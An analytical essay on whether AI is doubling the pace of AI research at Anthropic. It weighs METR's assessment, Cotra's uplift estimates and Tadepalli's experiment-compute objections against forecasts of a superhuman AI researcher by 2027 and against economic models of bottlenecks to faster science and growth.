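Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models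 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between the public and private statements fits the pressure to understate that Karnofsky had described, though he was describing an older version of the policy. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why the day after it appeared.

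A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose multipliers used to supply two thirds of the growth and training compute one third. To double the total growth rate while training compute grows as before, multipliers must supply 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 of the old total, or 2.5 times their former contribution. If they used to supply half, they must grow three times as fast as before. Cotra allowed for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

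Researchers find multipliers by testing ideas, which takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

A rate 2.5 times as high requires 2.5² = 6.25 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 6.25 / 2, or about 3.1 times, if experiment compute is double that trend.

| Rate of finding multipliers | Labour needed, experiment compute on trend | Labour needed, experiment compute at double its trend |
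|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6.25 times | about 3.1 times |
| 3 times as fast | 9 times | 4.5 times |

Cotra used the middle column and then raised the answer to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after several months researchers need more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12, though in informal Slack polls that they answered by choosing an emoji.

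An uplift of 10 is an extreme claim. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, interprets an uplift of 4 as meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its employees did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely for the models Anthropic had then. Cotra's figure would mean that each researcher did ten days' work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to divide up the work and wait for one another.

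### Other explanations for the acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. In that model, doubling experiment compute relative to trend makes researchers find multipliers 2<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.37, times as fast, which raises overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

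Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half if experiment compute has grown in proportion to uplift. He infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of how the company used its chips. His argument is still a serious problem for Cotra's estimate, as the table shows. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also contributed indirectly to the acceleration. But a feedback loop that depends on ever more chips can go only as fast as people can build and pay for them.

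Tadepalli also doubts that researchers believe in such large uplifts when they have to give something up for them. On Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 7 would be worth losing 91% of experiment compute, or 98% of the researchers if their contribution grows only with the square root of headcount. In an OpenAI survey of its own staff, the median researcher would give up to 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best available AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. Losing 30% of the compute would cut the rate of progress to 0.7<sup>0.45</sup>, or 0.85, of what it was, and an uplift of that size would make up the difference.

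This is a better question than asking people how many times faster they feel. But the staff were comparing new models with GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. If GPT-5.2 had made them 1.5 times as fast, the full uplift would be about 2. The survey was also of OpenAI staff, and Anthropic's researchers may be getting more from their models. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speedup.

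In 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models closed most of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models within about six months. If having the best internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled further ahead. Google's recovery therefore counts against the idea that AI's help already decides which company leads, though Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. AI could still be speeding up research at all three companies.

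Anthropic's faster progress may also come from an improvement that OpenAI made about a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that jump to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed.

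METR's report partly allows for this, since it attributes some of the acceleration in late 2025 to other factors. A single improvement in training should make the trend line steeper but still straight, while a feedback loop should keep bending it upward. The two are hard to tell apart with a year of noisy scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that METR's data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

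The strongest reply to the sceptics is that progress did speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that faster researchers could not have doubled the pace of progress if experiment compute were a strict limit. This argument rules out the most severe bottlenecks only if experiment compute stayed near its trend, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

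Cotra's 10 therefore looks too high as a central estimate. An uplift of 2 to 4 would fit Kwa's calculation and most of the table's right-hand column, and would still mean AI is making a real difference to the next generation of AI.

### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. An SAR is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It would comfortably meet Karnofsky's condition for the feedback loop.

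They reached this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match an acceleration of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. Nearly all these methods use data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If experiment compute caused half of the acceleration, several of the dates would move later together. The forecasters also could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been so wrong.

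They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Other fields may need data that an SAR would have to collect slowly in the real world, and METR's report gives people who already expected that obstacle no reason to change their minds. An SAR could therefore complete the feedback loop and still fall short of PASTA.

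Cautious forecasts about AI have done poorly lately, however. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts came closer but were still too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

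Company leaders were the exception in Todd's results, and their forecasts were slightly too optimistic. His scores are a good reason not to dismiss an SAR in 2027 just because it sounds too soon. But they are mostly for forecasts of measures such as benchmarks and revenue, and nobody yet has a record of predicting when AI will replace a whole team of researchers.

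## From automated research to faster science and growth

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses an imagined machine that instantly copies people to explain why more minds would mean faster growth. People have ideas, ideas make an economy more productive, and for most of history the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated. In the last few centuries, people began having fewer children as they got richer, which broke this feedback loop, and growth settled at a few percent a year. A machine that turned output directly into more minds would restore the loop, and so would PASTA, since it could also be copied.

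Karnofsky's worked example starts with 100 people who produce 100 units a year. Every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. If the population stayed at 100, output would grow by 5% every year. If people are copied and each person still has ideas at the same rate, output grows by 15.5% in the first year, because there are 10% more people and each produces 5% more. Growth passes 30% in the ninth year and 100% in the fifteenth.

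In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggested that PASTA might bring growth of 100% a year or more. He relied on two Open Philanthropy reports. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy, and found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* extrapolated the long historical acceleration in growth and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warned against putting too much weight on that projection.

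In the example, every idea is as easy to find as the last, but real ideas seem to get harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote. More researchers speed up progress only if their number grows faster than ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers has not grown that fast, but the number of copied AI researchers might.

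### Growth and productivity in 2026

By late 2026 AI had raised American output mainly through spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre turns out not to be useful. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the spending went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman described the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

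Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They concluded that AI's effect on productivity growth was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The think tank CSIS, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, points to weak growth in total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. Adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, it grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

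*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes the more optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from earlier investment. New technologies often follow this "J-curve", in which firms spend time and money reorganising before they see much benefit. The optimistic view may prove right, but the 0.07% is hard to reconcile with a productivity lift-off that had already started.

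Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the lack of any acceleration in growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

### The pace of science

Mathematics has clearly sped up. For science as a whole, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of paper counts. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and even if AI caused the whole difference, three times as many papers on fewer topics could mean much less than three times the progress. Most of the papers also predate the AI systems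 of 2026.

AI can help design a drug, but doctors still have to give it to patients for months to see what it does. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on average in the highest-dose group and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and a larger one has to confirm it. Takeda's zasocitinib, which chemists designed with physics simulations and machine learning, had got further by December 2025, when it succeeded in late-stage trials for psoriasis.

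### Thinking time and laboratory time

The parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to laboratory work and trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its old time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would run only twice as fast. If AI can speed up everything except a tenth of the work, the limit is tenfold.

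The law is too pessimistic when extra money can speed up the slow steps. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can move its budget to whatever is slowing it down. Suppose it spends half its money on thinking, and AI makes that thinking instant and free. The project then takes half as long. If the laboratory spends the savings on experiments, its experimental budget doubles and the time halves again, so the project runs four times as fast.

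| Share of the work AI can't speed up | Limit if that work keeps its old pace | Limit if the savings go into that work |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 4 times |
| A quarter | 4 times | 16 times |
| A tenth | 10 times | 100 times |

Jones calculates that AI, however capable, would have to take over about half of human researchers' work before progress could speed up tenfold. He assumes that a third of the research budget is spent on machines. If AI could improve only half of what those machines do and took over none of the human work, even infinite improvement would make progress only 1.44 times as fast. His model also fits an earlier study of hundreds of research fields, which found strong bottlenecks in all of them.

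Which column applies depends on the work. A company can buy more robots to test more recipes at once, but it can't speed up a trial that has to wait for patients to age. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar distinction between software, where an AI can test its ideas thousands of times on a computer, and drugs or chips, which need physical tests. Jones's model therefore predicts enormous gains in pure mathematics and modest ones in particle physics, and the first results roughly match this.

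### Weak links

Even if science does speed up, the economy may not follow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks, all of them essential, so that output depends most on whatever is scarcest. (This Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford.) If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

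(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti guess that cognitive work of the kind someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3.

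That result is sensitive to σ. The same automation raises GDP by half when σ is 0.5 and more than triples it when σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out Karnofsky's main mechanism, since it assumes that a third of the economy's work becomes free but includes no new inventions to speed up the rest.

Jones and Tonetti add inventions in a second model, where automation produces ideas and ideas bring more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that faster case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite incomes are impossible in a real economy, but the date falls inside Roodman's range. So the weak-links model doesn't rule out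 Karnofsky's explosion, but delays it until machines can do nearly everything, including jobs such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten classroom.

These projections rest on shaky historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks industries had automated, and themselves called the measurement "heroic". Halving those estimates cuts the minimum advantage they find for machines over people in private business from 3.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues instead that the model is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

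### Growth without research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI to make growth far faster, perhaps ten times or more, but unlike Karnofsky, they don't expect this to come mainly from automated research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development added about 0.4 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, so research explains roughly a fifth. Much of the rest came from giving workers more equipment, and some from better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company with a capable AI would usually earn more by selling it for ordinary work.

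They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks in an official survey of what medical scientists do, they judged that only 6 require only abstract reasoning. The most important of the 14 was following safety procedures with toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already have taken over a large share of other jobs.

The one-fifth figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures what research contributed when people had to do it. We can infer little from it about what a thousand times as much research would contribute, and Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points to growth. Their point about the order of events is stronger. If they are right, millions of people will notice AI in their own jobs well before it transforms science.

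### Ways round the laboratory

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that the need for experiments will slow AI-driven research, but think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI systems could run many experiments in parallel and replace others with simulations. They could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiment and extracting as much as possible from the data. At first people would do the physical work under AI direction, and robots would take over later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average pace of progress, since mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly even if drug development remained slow.

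That last reply works better for science than for the economy. A hundred years of progress in mathematics would be wonderful, but it wouldn't build houses or look after the elderly, and economic growth depends on that work too.

They also make the generous assumption that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, with no ceiling. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require about a 600-fold increase in research effort, raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and equipment, and expect AI to supply at least a ten-million-fold increase. Their formula gives thinking 70% of the weight and physical work 30%. If AI can't do that 30% and Benjamin Jones is right about bottlenecks, research can go no faster than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the old pace. Moving all the savings into laboratories raises the limit to about 11 times, just enough for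 a century of progress in a decade. Robots matter more than any of the other replies because they shrink the 30% itself.

### Water before it boils

Karnofsky compared AI to heating water, which gave him an answer to anyone who cites ordinary growth figures against his forecast. Water at 150°F bubbles no more than water at 70°F, but someone with a thermometer can predict that it will boil at 212°F. He compared this with January 2020, when there were few COVID-19 cases and little alarm, but cases were already growing fast enough to predict an emergency.

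Jones and Tonetti's model gives Karnofsky some support. In their slower scenario, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for stagnation grow almost identically for the next 75 years. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

The boiling-water analogy gives less support to the claim that growth will explode. We know the temperature at which water boils because people have boiled it before. Nobody has seen an economy reach the point where automation makes growth explode, so AI's rising test scores don't show how close we are to it. Karnofsky could also give the same answer every year, however long growth stayed ordinary, and it would sound just as plausible if growth were never going to explode.

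It also doesn't explain the absence of every other sign. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), technologies that affect the whole economy usually improve and get cheaper first, then firms invest in and adopt them, and only then does productivity rise. AI has passed the first stage and is partway through the second, so weak productivity figures in 2026 are about what one would expect on either view.

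They would be much harder to explain in the early 2030s if PASTA were close. Industries that can test their products on computers, such as software, should speed up first. Promising drugs should reach their first trials sooner, even if the trials take as long as ever. Research budgets should shift from salaries to laboratories, robots and trials, because another dollar would buy the most progress there. If the whole economy is starting to improve as fast as computers have, American growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario.
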